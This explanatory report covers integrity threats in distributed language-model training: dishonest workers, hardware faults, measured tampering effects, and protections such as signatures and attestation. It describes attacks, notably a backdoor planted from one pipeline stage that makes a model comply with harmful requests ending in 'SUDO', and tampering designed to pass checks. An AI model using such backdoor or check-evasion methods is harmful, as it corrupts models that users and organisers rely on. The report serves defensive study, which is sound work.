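# Integrity checks on activations and gradients exchanged during distributed training

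## What do training workers send one another, and who could alter it?

Distributed training means training one neural network on many machines at once. In each of many training steps, the network makes predictions on a batch of data, a loss function scores the errors, and backpropagation calculates how each weight (an adjustable number in the network) should change to lower the loss. Large language models are too big to train on a single processor. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs). The machines, or workers, split the job and pass intermediate results to one another throughout, so each worker relies on numbers that others computed. If those numbers are wrong, through malice or a fault, the error can end up in the weights. Integrity checks aim to detect wrong numbers and identify which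 worker sent them.

Large runs combine several ways of splitting the job. In *data parallelism*, several workers hold the same weights and process different data. Each computes a parameter gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to its weights, and the workers average these gradients so they all make the same update. In *pipeline parallelism*, each worker holds one stage, a group of consecutive layers. It sends its output, the activation, to the next stage and later receives an activation gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to that activation.

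*Tensor parallelism* splits the matrix multiplications within a single layer across workers. The workers must combine partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, which can be impractical over the slower links between servers, according to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021). Tensor-parallel groups therefore tend to run inside one server with one owner, so an analysis of tampering can treat each group as a single worker.

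### One training step

*Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* (Snewin) describes software that the company Pluralis Research built for training over the internet. Its example is a model with 7.5 billion weights and 32 layers. The model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) by 4,096 numbers of four bytes each, and reads text in sequences of about 4,000 tokens. If this model is cut into four stages of eight layers, and each stage has two replicas (workers with the same layers but different data), there are eight workers. The notation (s,r), for the worker that holds replica r of stage s, follows *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), a study of tampering in pipelines.

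On the forward pass, worker (1,1) runs a sequence of text through layers 1 to 8 and sends the resulting activation, h(1,1), to worker (2,1). That worker runs layers 9 to 16 and sends h(2,1) to (3,1), which sends h(3,1) to (4,1). Worker (4,1) finishes the prediction and computes the loss. Workers (1,2) to (4,2) do the same with another sequence.

The workers then send gradients in the opposite direction. Worker (4,1) computes g(4,1), the derivative of the loss with respect to the activation it received, and sends it to (3,1). Worker (3,1) uses it to compute g(3,1), which it sends to (2,1), and so on back to stage 1. Each worker also computes the parameter gradient for its own eight layers and keeps it.

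After a set number of sequences, the replicas of each stage average their parameter gradients, so (1,1) averages with (1,2), (2,1) with (2,2), and likewise for stages 3 and 4. In ring all-reduce, a common procedure for this, the workers form a logical ring and each cuts its gradient into as many chunks as there are workers. The chunks go round the ring once to collect the sums and once more to distribute them. According to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), each of p workers sends 2(p−1)/p times the size of the gradient, which for two replicas equals the size of one gradient. Both replicas then apply the same update and again hold the same weights.

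| Message | Route | How often | Size before compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation h(s,r) | (s,r) to (s+1,r) | once per sequence | 67 MB |
| Activation gradient g(s,r) | (s,r) to (s−1,r) | once per sequence | 67 MB |
| Parameter gradient | between (s,1) and (s,2) | once per step | about 6.4 GB |

An activation's size is sequences × tokens per sequence × width × bytes per number, which here is 1 × 4,096 × 4,096 × 4 bytes. The parameter gradient is about 800 MB per layer regardless of how much data a step covers, while activation traffic grows with every sequence. In this configuration, about 95 activations take up as many bytes as one averaging message. Real steps cover more data than that (the Agora run used 2,048 samples per step, shared among the replicas of a stage), so a checker would mostly have to examine activations and their gradients.

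Home connections are too slow for such traffic. By Snewin's figures, sending one activation takes about five seconds at 100 megabits per second, compared with 5.6 milliseconds over a data centre's InfiniBand links. Pluralis therefore compresses activations about a hundredfold and, in the run that Snewin describes, parameter gradients 64-fold. Other designs average less often. In Agora, Pluralis's newer system, replicas update their weights separately and average a small fraction of them every 20 steps. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which participants train alone for 30 steps and then send a *pseudo-gradient*, a compressed record of how much their weights have changed. Integrity checks on these systems have to work with such compressed or less frequent messages.

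The fixed grid is also a simplification. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with routes that change from one small batch to the next, because cheap or volunteered machines differ in speed and drop out without warning. A lightweight program called the trainer looks up which workers currently serve a stage and picks one, favouring the faster ones. If that worker fails to answer, the trainer tries another and bans the first until it announces itself again. So h(1,1) may go to (2,1) and the next activation to (2,2), which means one dishonest worker in stage 2 can handle data from every worker in stage 1.

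Agora follows SWARM in never passing activations directly between workers. A trainer receives each activation and forwards it, so Dolatabadi and colleagues put their checks in the trainers. They assume that the project's organiser runs the trainers, which is a real restriction because participants ran them in the original SWARM.

### Where a wrong message comes from

Suppose worker (3,1) receives a wrong h(2,1). Somebody on the network link may have changed it. Worker (2,1) may have sent something other than the result of its assigned computation. Or the processor in (2,1) may have made an unintended arithmetic error.

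Encryption and digital signatures protect activations and gradients only on the link between workers. In a SWARM-like system, this data also passes through the trainer, so a dishonest trainer could alter it along the way.

A dishonest worker is harder to deal with, because its neighbour has nothing to compare the message with. *Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024), an early threat model for pipeline training, describes a stage that sends only zeros. The next stage cannot tell that the zeros are false, so it can only compute on them and pass the result along. False messages are easier to detect when workers average gradients, because the replicas' parameter gradients all estimate the same quantity and, with enough replicas, an outlier stands out. Researchers call a worker *Byzantine* if it may send anything, whether through malice or fault.

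Faulty hardware can alter what workers send without any attacker. *Silent data corruption* is a hardware fault that produces a wrong result without raising an error. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, describe how the wrong value is treated as valid and spreads through activations and gradients into the weights, sometimes while the loss looks normal. This happens regularly in large training runs. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites industry reports in which Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent corruption, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. On a Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, counted 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silent corruption, 5.5% of the total, and traced them to seven machines. In one case, 32 neighbouring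 weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. These counts include only the corruption that was noticed.

An *adaptive attacker* knows which check is in use and shapes the tampering to pass it. Hardware faults don't adapt in this way, so a check's good record against them is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker.

Errors also spread between workers, which makes it harder to identify the worker at fault. If (2,1) sends a false activation, the honest workers (3,1) and (4,1) compute correctly on bad input and send bad output, so a checker that examines only output may flag them. During the backward pass, the error also enters the gradients of stages 2 and 1, and gradient averaging spreads it to the other replica. One false activation can thus affect every weight in the model. A false activation gradient affects fewer weights. For example, g(3,1) influences only the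 updates of stages 2 and 1.

### What a dishonest participant wants

Some attackers want to stop the training or ruin the model. When Lu and colleagues flipped the signs of activations and added noise to gradients, the model failed to converge. Such crude sabotage shows up in the loss, so the organiser learns that something is wrong, but not who did it.

Others want payment for work they have not done. Snewin points out that random numbers take less computation to produce than true gradients. Copying a neighbour's result also takes little computation. Covenant-72B, which rewards participants through a blockchain, uses a validator to measure how much a submitted pseudo-gradient lowers the loss on data assigned to that participant and on data that was not. If the update helps more on the unassigned data, the participant gets a negative score. A check against this kind of cheating has to make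 it cost more, on average, than it saves, which does not require catching every false message.

That reasoning fails for an attacker who wants to plant hidden behaviour and will spend the resources to do so. A *backdoor* is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) planted one in a one-billion-weight Llama model. The attacker controlled only the second of four stages and could not directly see the text going in or coming out. The attacker trained a corrupted version of that stage beforehand, then gradually added the difference to the stage's weights during the shared run. The finished model complied with harmful requests that ended in the word SUDO, while its loss on ordinary data stayed close to that of a clean run.

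In this attack, the worker's layers have the wrong weights, but each message is the correct output of those layers. A checker who tests only whether a message follows from the sender's current weights will accept it. To detect the attack, the checker has to know what the weights should be.

### Volunteer networks and company clusters

The risk of tampering is greatest in open volunteer networks, because anyone may join, rewards give a motive to cheat, and the organiser cannot inspect a stranger's machine. Pluralis's Agora run trained a model of 8.6 billion weights for 40 days on 330 contributors' nodes. There were 669 arrivals and 607 departures, so a checker had little time to build up a record of any contributor's behaviour. Pluralis verified each newcomer's software package and let only its own machines compute the averages. Snewin calls the code check in an earlier Pluralis run, Node-0,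 a weak form of verification, and expects that later runs will also need to check each stage's work.

How a project divides the model determines which messages strangers exchange. Each Covenant-72B participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and held the entire model, so activations never left the participant's own machines and only pseudo-gradients needed checking. Agora admitted people with a single consumer graphics card, but this required sending activations between strangers. INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet-wide run, accepted only approved participants, which limits who could alter the tensors but does not check the tensors themselves.

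Inside one company's data centre, the operator owns the machines and links and installs the software. A worker there would be dishonest only if an insider or intruder had compromised it, and hardware faults are the everyday concern. The operator can also run controlled tests on its servers, which an organiser of volunteers cannot do. Salpekar and colleagues ran identical training steps on individual servers, with the sources of numerical variation switched off, and looked for servers whose results differed. Even so, tracking down a cause took from several hours to several days. Meta's network for 100,000 GPUs spans several buildings, and its design keeps each replica of the model within one building while gradients for averaging travel between buildings.

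### Terms for judging a check

A *hash* is a short value of fixed length, often 32 bytes, that a function computes from data of any length. With a cryptographic hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same value. Two workers can therefore compare 67 MB activations by exchanging 32 bytes. However, this only tests whether the activations are exactly equal. A difference in the last digit of one number changes the whole hash, and honest machines produce such differences because of nondeterminism.

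An *honest majority* means that fewer than half of the workers in a group are malicious. In a pipeline, this condition must hold within each stage, because only replicas of the same stage can replace one another. In the eight-worker example, one malicious worker is enough to break it. If (2,1) and (2,2) return different results for the same input, one of them is wrong, but there is no way to tell which from the mismatch alone.

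With many replicas, random assignment of workers to stages helps. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that with p stages of d replicas each, every stage keeps its honest majority with probability at least 1−ε as long as the total number of malicious workers is at most

dp/2 − p·√((d/2)·ln(p/ε)).

For four stages of 100 replicas and ε = 0.01, the formula allows 130 malicious workers out of 400. Most of the paper's experiments use sixteen stages of eight replicas, for which the formula gives a negative number at the same ε, so there is no guarantee. Those experiments fix the malicious share in each stage instead of assigning workers at random. Real systems do not always assign workers at random either. Agora, for example, sends newcomers to whichever stage is short of workers.

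*Precision* is the share of accused workers who are guilty, *recall* is the share of guilty workers whom the check accuses, and *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two. If 20 of 100 workers are guilty and a check accuses 24 workers, 18 of them correctly, precision is 18/24, or 75%, and recall is 18/20, or 90%. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90), or about 82%. Removing the accused workers excludes six honest ones and leaves two attackers, and F1 does not measure how much harm those two can do.

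Precision also depends on how many workers are malicious. The check in the example wrongly flags 6 of 80 honest workers, or 7.5%. In a network with one malicious worker among 100, the same check would flag about seven honest ones, and its precision would fall to roughly 11%. Dolatabadi and colleagues make 25% to 37.5% of the workers in each attacked stage malicious in their main experiments, so their precision figures do not carry over directly to a network in which nearly everyone is honest.

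## How much harm can altered activations and gradients do?

Two groups of researchers have measured the harm by training language models with dishonest workers in the pipeline and no checks. Some alterations made almost no difference, while others kept the model from learning anything useful. Both groups report the model's loss on text held back from training, or its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 40 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

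### A single pipeline with one dishonest stage

In the earlier experiments, Lu and colleagues split each model across six machines, one stage per machine with no replicas, and fine-tuned it, which means they trained an already trained model further. They treated the first and last stages as honest because these hold the data and the labels. During an attacked iteration, one stage in between altered what it sent. In the forward attack, it reversed the sign of every number in its activation. In the backward attack, it replaced the activation gradient with random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, defines the attack rate as the share of training iterations that the attacker disrupts.

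Perplexity after fine-tuning, by attack and attack rate:

| Model and text | No attack | Forward, 0.3 | Forward, 0.7 | Backward, 0.3 | Backward, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, Wikipedia | 29.8 | 24.8 | 52.4 | 27.7 | 2,128 |
| OPT-350M, arXiv abstracts | 22.6 | 20.9 | 1,384 | 56.1 | 1,384 |
| OPT-350M, web pages | 41.4 | 38.3 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
| GPT2-1.5B, Wikipedia | 40.1 | 56.4 | 2,504 | 25.5 | 788 |
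| GPT2-1.5B, arXiv abstracts | 35.3 | 28.9 | 843 | 23.4 | 275 |
| GPT2-1.5B, web pages | 53.4 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

At an attack rate of 0.7, perplexity rose between 8-fold and 87-fold in eleven of the twelve cases. In the other case, OPT on Wikipedia text under the forward attack, it rose by about 75%. At a rate of 0.3, the results were erratic. GPT-2's perplexity on web pages rose about 19-fold under the forward attack, but in seven of the twelve cases the attacked model had lower perplexity than the clean one.

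Lu and colleagues suggest that the honest iterations outweighed the attacked ones and that the clean models had overfitted, meaning that they did worse on new text after long training on the same text. The 2023 version adds that the experiments did not use dropout, a standard technique that reduces overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. By this explanation, occasional tampering had a similar effect. Consistent with this, the group's defence, which skips suspect layers, also produced models that beat the clean ones. But overfitted models are a poor baseline, and some of the seven apparent improvements might turn out to be damage when compared with a well-trained clean model.

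The forward attack harmed OPT far more at a rate of 0.5 than at 0.3. Perplexity on arXiv abstracts was 20.9 at a rate of 0.3, 602 at 0.5 and 1,384 at 0.7. For Bloom-7B, which has seven billion weights and was the largest model in these runs, the attack at a rate of 0.5 raised perplexity on the same text from 59 to 818.

The experiments do not show whether forward or backward tampering is worse, because the two attacks changed the messages in different ways. The experiments also used only one pipeline, so an attacked iteration had no honest replicas to dilute the damage.

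### Seven kinds of tampering among 128 workers

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested the same alterations on both activations and gradients. They trained a Llama-3-style model of 0.6 billion weights from scratch on C4, a collection of web text. Each of its 16 layers was a stage with eight replicas, for a total of 128 simulated workers. After 1,000 honest steps, attackers began to tamper in groups of six, and training ran until step 5,000. Two of the eight workers in each attacked stage were malicious, and the first stage and the last two had only honest workers.

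Without an attack, the model reached a validation loss of 3.821. The losses with attackers and no checks were:

| Alteration | What the attacker sends | Activations altered | Activation gradients altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | all zeros | 11.761 | 3.942 |
| Constant | all ones | 7.778 | 10.630 |
| Random values | random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 7.778 | 9.595 |
| Scaling | the true message multiplied by −1 | 4.109 | 3.893 |
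| Random signs | the true message with 1% of signs flipped | 4.670 | 3.982 |
| Random signs | 10% flipped | 4.619 | 3.994 |
| Random signs | 30% flipped | 4.567 | 3.933 |
| Delay | the attacker's own message from 100 steps earlier | 7.675 | 10.157 |
| Bias addition | the true message plus random noise | 3.892 | 10.813 |
| Invisible noise | noise built from the mean and spread of the true values, 90% setting | 7.675 | 4.218 |
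| Invisible noise | 95% setting | 7.677 | 4.174 |
| Invisible noise | 99% setting | 7.682 | 4.176 |

Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so an increase in loss multiplies perplexity. Invisible noise at the 99% setting raised the loss by 3.861 when attackers applied it to activations, which made perplexity about 47.5 times (e^3.861) that of the unattacked model. The same alteration to activation gradients raised the loss by 0.355, which made perplexity about 1.43 times as high.

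The loss from altered activations depends on how much information about the text survives. Sending ones, random values, delayed activations or invisible noise gives the next stage no information about the current text, and the loss ends between 7.67 and 7.78 in each case. This is consistent with a model that ignores context and predicts each token from its overall frequency. Alterations that preserve some of the information do less damage. For example, adding noise to the activations raised the loss by only 0.071.

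The result for zeros has a different explanation. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and a model that gives each of them the same probability has a loss of ln(128,256), or about 11.76. Layers of this type turn an input of zeros into an output of zeros, so every token gets the same score. The loss was 11.761 on C4 and on the other two text collections used, FineWeb and OpenWebText. Damaged weights alone would be unlikely to produce the same loss on all three, so the attackers were probably still tampering while the loss was measured. If so, the figures for altered activations reflect both lasting damage to the weights and tampering during the test. The figures for altered gradients do not have this problem, because measuring a loss requires no backward pass.

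A quarter of the workers could do this much harm because each sequence passes through many stages. If two of eight workers are malicious in each of 13 stages and their positions are random, the chance that a sequence passes through none of them is 0.75^13, or 2.4%. With 5% malicious workers per stage, that chance would be 0.95^13, or about 51%. The losses in the table therefore apply to a heavily infiltrated network and do not show how much harm one or two attackers would do.

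Dolatabadi and colleagues report that some attacks harm training within a few iterations, so a check that looks at only an occasional message may catch them too late. They also ran a mixture of attacks on 128 separate cloud machines with SWARM's changing routes, where three of the eight workers in each attacked stage were malicious. Without a check, these attacks also disrupted training.

### Why the direction matters

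Invisible noise did far more harm when applied to activations than to activation gradients, while the opposite was true of added noise. Dolatabadi and colleagues point to differences between the forward and backward passes in the size of the numbers and in how many layers an alteration reaches.

Activations are orders of magnitude larger than activation gradients, so noise that only slightly disturbs an activation may overwhelm a gradient. In the cloud run, 32 trainers kept running averages of activation gradients, and these averages differed from one another by only about 10^-7. This figure measures spread, not size, but it suggests that the gradients themselves were tiny. Random numbers of ordinary size would be vastly larger, and once they are in one replica's parameter gradient, they can outweigh the other seven replicas' gradients in the average.

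These runs used gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit. Clipping limits the size of the update that a huge false gradient can cause, but it shrinks the correct part of the gradient along with the noise, so the update still follows the direction of the noise.

When an alteration is proportional to the message, this difference in size cancels out, and tampering with activations does more harm. This is partly because a false activation can affect every weight in the model, while a false activation gradient affects only the stages before the attacker's.

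Averaging also protects better against proportional changes to gradients. The backward pass is linear in the gradient it receives, so multiplying a gradient by −1 at one stage reverses the parameter gradients of the earlier stages in that pipeline. If this happens in two of eight replicas, the average is roughly (6 − 2)/8, or half, of the correct gradient, and it still points in the right direction. AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, divides each weight's update by the usual size of its gradient, so a uniformly smaller gradient makes little difference. Replacing gradients with zeros does limited harm for the same reason. The affected replicas contribute nothing to the earlier stages' gradients, and the other replicas contribute as usual.

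For small changes to activations, Dolatabadi and colleagues put the effect of reach into a formula. If a share γ of the workers in stage s each shift their activation by at most ε, the averaged parameter gradient of that stage shifts by at most

γ · G(s) · ε, where G(s) = Lθ(s) · Lf(s+1) · … · Lf(p).

Here p is the number of stages, Lθ(s) limits how strongly the output of stage s reacts to a change in its weights, and each Lf limits how strongly a later stage reacts to a change in its input. If every later stage could enlarge a change by a factor of 1.2, a change made with 12 stages still to come could grow by a factor of 1.2^12, or 8.9, and one made with two stages to come by a factor of 1.44. The formula therefore allows an attacker to do more harm from an early stage. But it gives only an upper limit and relies on a linear approximation, so it is of little use for predicting the effect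 of replacing an activation outright. The experiments don't test whether attacks from early stages do more harm, because they spread the attackers over all the middle stages.

The size and reach of an alteration don't explain every result. Gradients from 100 steps earlier should be roughly normal in size, yet they pushed the loss above 10 on all three text collections. Flipping 1% of the signs did more harm than flipping all of them, in both the forward and backward directions and on all three collections. One possible reason is that, unlike random flips, a complete reversal follows a fixed rule that later layers can learn to work around, and two complete reversals of a gradient in the same pipeline cancel out.

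Research on hardware faults gives a different ranking. *LLM-PRISM*, which simulated a single defective GPU over 7,664 training runs, treats errors in parameter gradients as more lasting than errors in activations, because gradients go straight into the weights, whereas the network uses an activation once and discards it. That view is reasonable for a rare fault, whose effect on the other gradients lasts only one step, but it does not fit an attacker who alters activations at every step. The study also found that models withstand infrequent errors, but that errors in some circuits and number formats make training diverge even at moderate rates. A single flipped bit can turn 3.141 into 3,248 if it is in the exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale.

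### Smaller and less visible harm

Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the harm from alterations that their check misses as limited. Flipped gradient signs are the main example. With 1% of signs flipped and no check, the loss was 3.982, which is 0.161 above the unattacked run. This increase is minor compared with a collapsed model, but substantial for an organiser who pays for computing time. Training the same model without an attack for six times as long, 30,000 steps instead of 5,000, lowered the loss by only 0.474, so the attack raised the loss by about a third as much as the longer training lowered it.

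The smallest differences in the table are less certain because each figure comes from one run. On FineWeb, two unattacked runs, one with the check and one without, ended 0.022 apart. The 0.071 rise from adding noise to activations is only about three times that gap. However, a similar rise appeared on all three text collections, so chance is a less likely explanation.

Training was also short. At 96 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, 5,000 steps cover about 490 million tokens, less than one per weight in the model. The results do not show whether a small loss gap would close or widen over a full-length run, or how well a damaged model would recover after the attackers left. Larger models may also respond differently. When the group added noise to activation gradients in a 1.2-billion-weight model, their check banned none of the attackers, yet the final loss was 3.805, compared with 3.723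 without an attack. In the smaller model without a check, the alteration of the same name raised the loss to 10.813.

Validation loss is a suitable measure of disruption, which is the aim of nearly all these attacks, but it is a poor measure of targeted harm. The backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted from a single stage hardly changed validation loss, so it would rank among the mildest attacks in the table by that measure.

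## Is it enough to encrypt and sign the traffic?

Encryption and signatures stop people on the network from altering what workers send, but they do not stop a worker from sending a false result. They add little overhead on slow links but a noticeable amount on fast ones, which is partly why many data-centre links do not use them.

### How a receiver detects an altered message

Encryption alone does not prevent tampering. AES-GCM, a standard method on fast links, encrypts data by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits, so flipping a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted data. Each number in an uncompressed activation has a sign bit, so with encryption alone, someone on the network could reverse every sign without being able to read the numbers. Lu and colleagues tested this sign reversal as their forward attack.

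AES-GCM therefore adds a *message authentication code*, a short tag that depends on both the data and a secret key. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how this works on the connections of NVIDIA's chips. Applied to worker (2,1) sending h(2,1) to worker (3,1), the steps are:

1. The two workers agree on a secret key, and each starts a counter.
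2. Worker (2,1) encrypts the activation with the key and the counter, computes the tag and sends both.
3. Worker (3,1) computes the tag for the data it received, using its own copy of the key and its own counter.
4. If the tags match, (3,1) decrypts the activation and uses it. If they differ, it reports an error.

Someone who alters the data cannot compute the matching tag without the key, and a guess at a 16-byte tag succeeds with probability 2^−128. Resending an old activation with its original tag also fails, because the receiver's counter has advanced.

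Both workers hold the same key, so either could have produced a given tag. A *digital signature* removes this ambiguity by using two keys. Worker (2,1) hashes the activation and signs the hash with a private key that no one else has. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. (Nertney and Mandakolathur call the AES-GCM tag a digital signature, but it is a shared-key code.) An old signature stays valid, so the signed data should also include the training step, the sequence and the intended recipient.

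Encryption adds negligible time on a home connection. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, put the limit for AES-GCM at about 13.9 GB per second on one core of a server processor. At that speed, a 67 MB activation takes 5 milliseconds to encrypt and about five seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. Sending it over InfiniBand takes 5.6 milliseconds, so encrypting it on one core before sending would nearly double the total time. Fast links therefore need dedicated encryption circuits or many cores.

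### Which links have this protection

Many training programs use the software library PyTorch to connect their workers. According to PyTorch's *SECURITY.md*, its distributed functions send data unencrypted and have no authorisation protocol, for performance reasons. They also accept connections from anywhere, so anyone with access to the network can run their own code on the workers. An intruder who can do this has little need to alter activations in transit. The functions are intended only for internal networks.

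The fast links between servers have similar gaps. They commonly use *remote direct memory access* (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving its operating system. InfiniBand networks work this way, and the RoCE v2 protocol does the same over Ethernet. RDMA has no built-in encryption or authentication, according to *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026). RoCE has access keys and checks packet numbers, but *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) calls these protections insufficient and cites earlier work in which researchers easily hijacked existing connections. Ordinary network checksums don't help against an attacker. They use no secret key, so anyone who alters a packet can recompute them.

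Many RDMA network cards can encrypt traffic in hardware, for example with Google's PSP protocol, which *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes as needing no work from the main processor. But such cards are expensive and tie the buyer to one vendor, according to *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*. Operators can also use MACsec, an older Ethernet standard, but it mainly protects direct connections from one port to the next, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* explains. Each switch on the route therefore handles the data unprotected, and a compromised switch could change it.

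The Ultra Ethernet standard, released in June 2025, has an optional security layer that protects data from end to end, so the switches don't have to be trusted. *Ultra Ethernet’s Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) describes this layer, which adds a counter and a 16-byte tag to each packet. If a packet holds 4,096 bytes of data, a 67 MB activation needs 16,384 packets, and their tags add about 0.4% to the traffic. However, under the strictest assumptions, a key can protect only 2^27 packets, or 550 GB at this packet size, which a sender at 400 gigabits per second would transmit in 11 seconds. The standard therefore includes ways to replace keys automatically.

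All members of an Ultra Ethernet security domain hold the same master key. The standard can give each sender a separate key, but these keys are derived from the master key and the sender's address, so any member could compute another member's key. A valid authentication tag therefore shows only that a packet came from some member of the domain. This is enough to keep outsiders out, but it doesn't identify a dishonest member.

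Protecting each link separately also lets the trainer in SWARM-like systems alter an activation and compute a fresh tag for the second link. If node (2,1) signs the activation and node (3,1) checks that signature, the trainer can still read the activation but cannot change it undetected.

Within a server, GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection. Hopper GPUs leave this link unencrypted when eight of them work together, while the newer Blackwell GPUs can encrypt it in hardware. Asad and Grunseid found that turning on Blackwell's secure mode, which includes this encryption, slowed all-reduce from 185 to 156 GB per second (16%) and all-to-all exchanges from 149 to 130 GB per second (13%). Their text gives 10% for both, which does not match these speeds.

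### A valid signature on a false activation

Suppose worker (2,1) is dishonest. It computes the correct h(2,1), flips the sign of every value, hashes the altered activation and signs the hash with its private key. Worker (3,1) finds the signature valid, because the activation did come from (2,1) and nobody changed it on the way, so it uses the altered activation in its own computation.

Every alteration that Dolatabadi and colleagues tested would also pass a signature check, because the attackers in those experiments were workers with valid keys. Even the delay attack would pass, since the worker can attach the current step number to its own activation from 100 steps earlier and sign it again. Hardware faults pass too, because a processor that makes an arithmetic error then signs the wrong result.

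A signature does provide evidence of who sent what. If (3,1) reports that it received zeros and (2,1) denies sending them, a message authentication code cannot settle the dispute, because either worker could have computed it. With a signature, (3,1) can show the organiser the zeros and (2,1)'s signature on them. Signatures also protect an honest worker that receives bad data. If a checker finds that the output of (3,1) is wrong, (3,1) can present its signed input and show that it processed that input correctly. The checker can then trace the signed activations back to the first stage whose output does not follow from its input.

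Signatures alone can sometimes prove that a worker broke the rules. If the rules allow only one result per sequence and step, two different activations signed by the same worker and labeled with the same sequence and step prove a violation without any recomputation. Usually, though, someone still has to show that the signed numbers are wrong.

Storing a hash and a signature as evidence takes only about 100 bytes, and a Merkle tree (a tree of hashes) lets one signature cover many messages. But a hash cannot show how an activation differs from the correct one, so someone has to keep the 67 MB activation or be able to reproduce it. An outside auditor could also collect records with network taps or attested network cards.

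Signed messages are harder to use as evidence when replicas average their gradients in a ring, because each worker passes on a running sum. If worker 3 sends a wrong sum, the error may have come from worker 1. To find a worker's contribution, a checker would need the signed sums that the worker received and sent, and could then subtract the first from the second.

A signature also identifies only a key, so in an open network an expelled volunteer can return with a new key unless the organiser makes identities hard to obtain.

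### Hardware that certifies its own code

A signature would mean more if the signing key were available only to the correct training program. *Trusted execution environments* aim to provide this. They are protected areas of a processor that the machine's owner can start and stop but cannot read or alter. Vendors call their use *confidential computing*. A remote party checks such a machine by *attestation*:

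1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware records a hash of the software it loads.
3. The chip signs this hash and sends it to the organiser.
4. The organiser checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hash with that of the agreed training program.

The organiser could then admit only machines that pass, and the training program could create a signing key inside the protected area. If the owner of (2,1) changed the program to reverse signs, the hash would change and the organiser would refuse the machine. The backdoor attack by Ersoy and colleagues would also fail if the approved program loaded only the agreed starting weights and gave the owner no way to edit them.

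Attestation does not show that the approved program is free of bugs or that its training data is sound. It also does nothing about silent data corruption.

On current systems, the protected area covers a virtual machine on an Intel or AMD server processor and the GPUs. The processor's memory is encrypted, but it is less clear whether GPU memory is too. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Hopper leaves it unencrypted and Blackwell encrypts it, whereas Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, describe it as unencrypted in both. GPU memory sits in the same package as the GPU, so it is harder to reach than a cable.

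### Several machines

On Hopper and Blackwell, one protected virtual machine can include up to eight GPUs. Larger jobs have to connect several of these machines, and confidential mode slows communication between them. As Asad and Grunseid explain, it blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so data has to pass through the CPU on both sides, using an encrypted staging area called a bounce buffer.

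Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across machines, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Large transfers between processor and GPU ran at about 9.6 GB per second. At that rate, a 67 MB activation would need about 7 milliseconds to leave one GPU and another 7 to enter the next, on top of 5.6 milliseconds on an InfiniBand link. A 6.4 GB parameter gradient would need about 0.7 seconds at each end. Some of this time could overlap with other work. The extra time would hardly matter on a home connection, where the network transfer takes seconds.

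Intel and AMD have developed direct encrypted connections to devices that would avoid the bounce buffer, but NVIDIA did not yet support them on its GPUs, according to *EnclaveX* (2026). NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 instead extends protection to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors and encrypts every connection among them, VentureBeat reports. The platform is now in production, and NVIDIA advertises network encryption at up to 800 gigabits per second, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. Attesting so many parts as one system is a separate problem, discussed in a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026).

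### What it costs in training

Two companies that work on confidential computing measured the slowdown on single servers with eight GPUs:

| Measured by | GPUs | Training job | Extra time for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 (Blackwell) | 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 (Blackwell) | same model, 8-bit numbers | 24% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 (Blackwell) | 43-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model | 11% |
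| Verma and Drean | H200 (Hopper) | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | H200 (Hopper) | Gemma 4 31B, small added set of weights | 48% |
| Verma and Drean | B300 (Blackwell) | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | B300 (Blackwell) | Llama 3.3 70B, small added set of weights | 42% |

Verma and Drean report these results as lost throughput. A loss of 18%, for example, means the same work takes about 1.22 times as long (1/0.82). Their figures come from one run per setting, and the models and software differ between the two studies, so the table gives a range but cannot be used to rank the chips.

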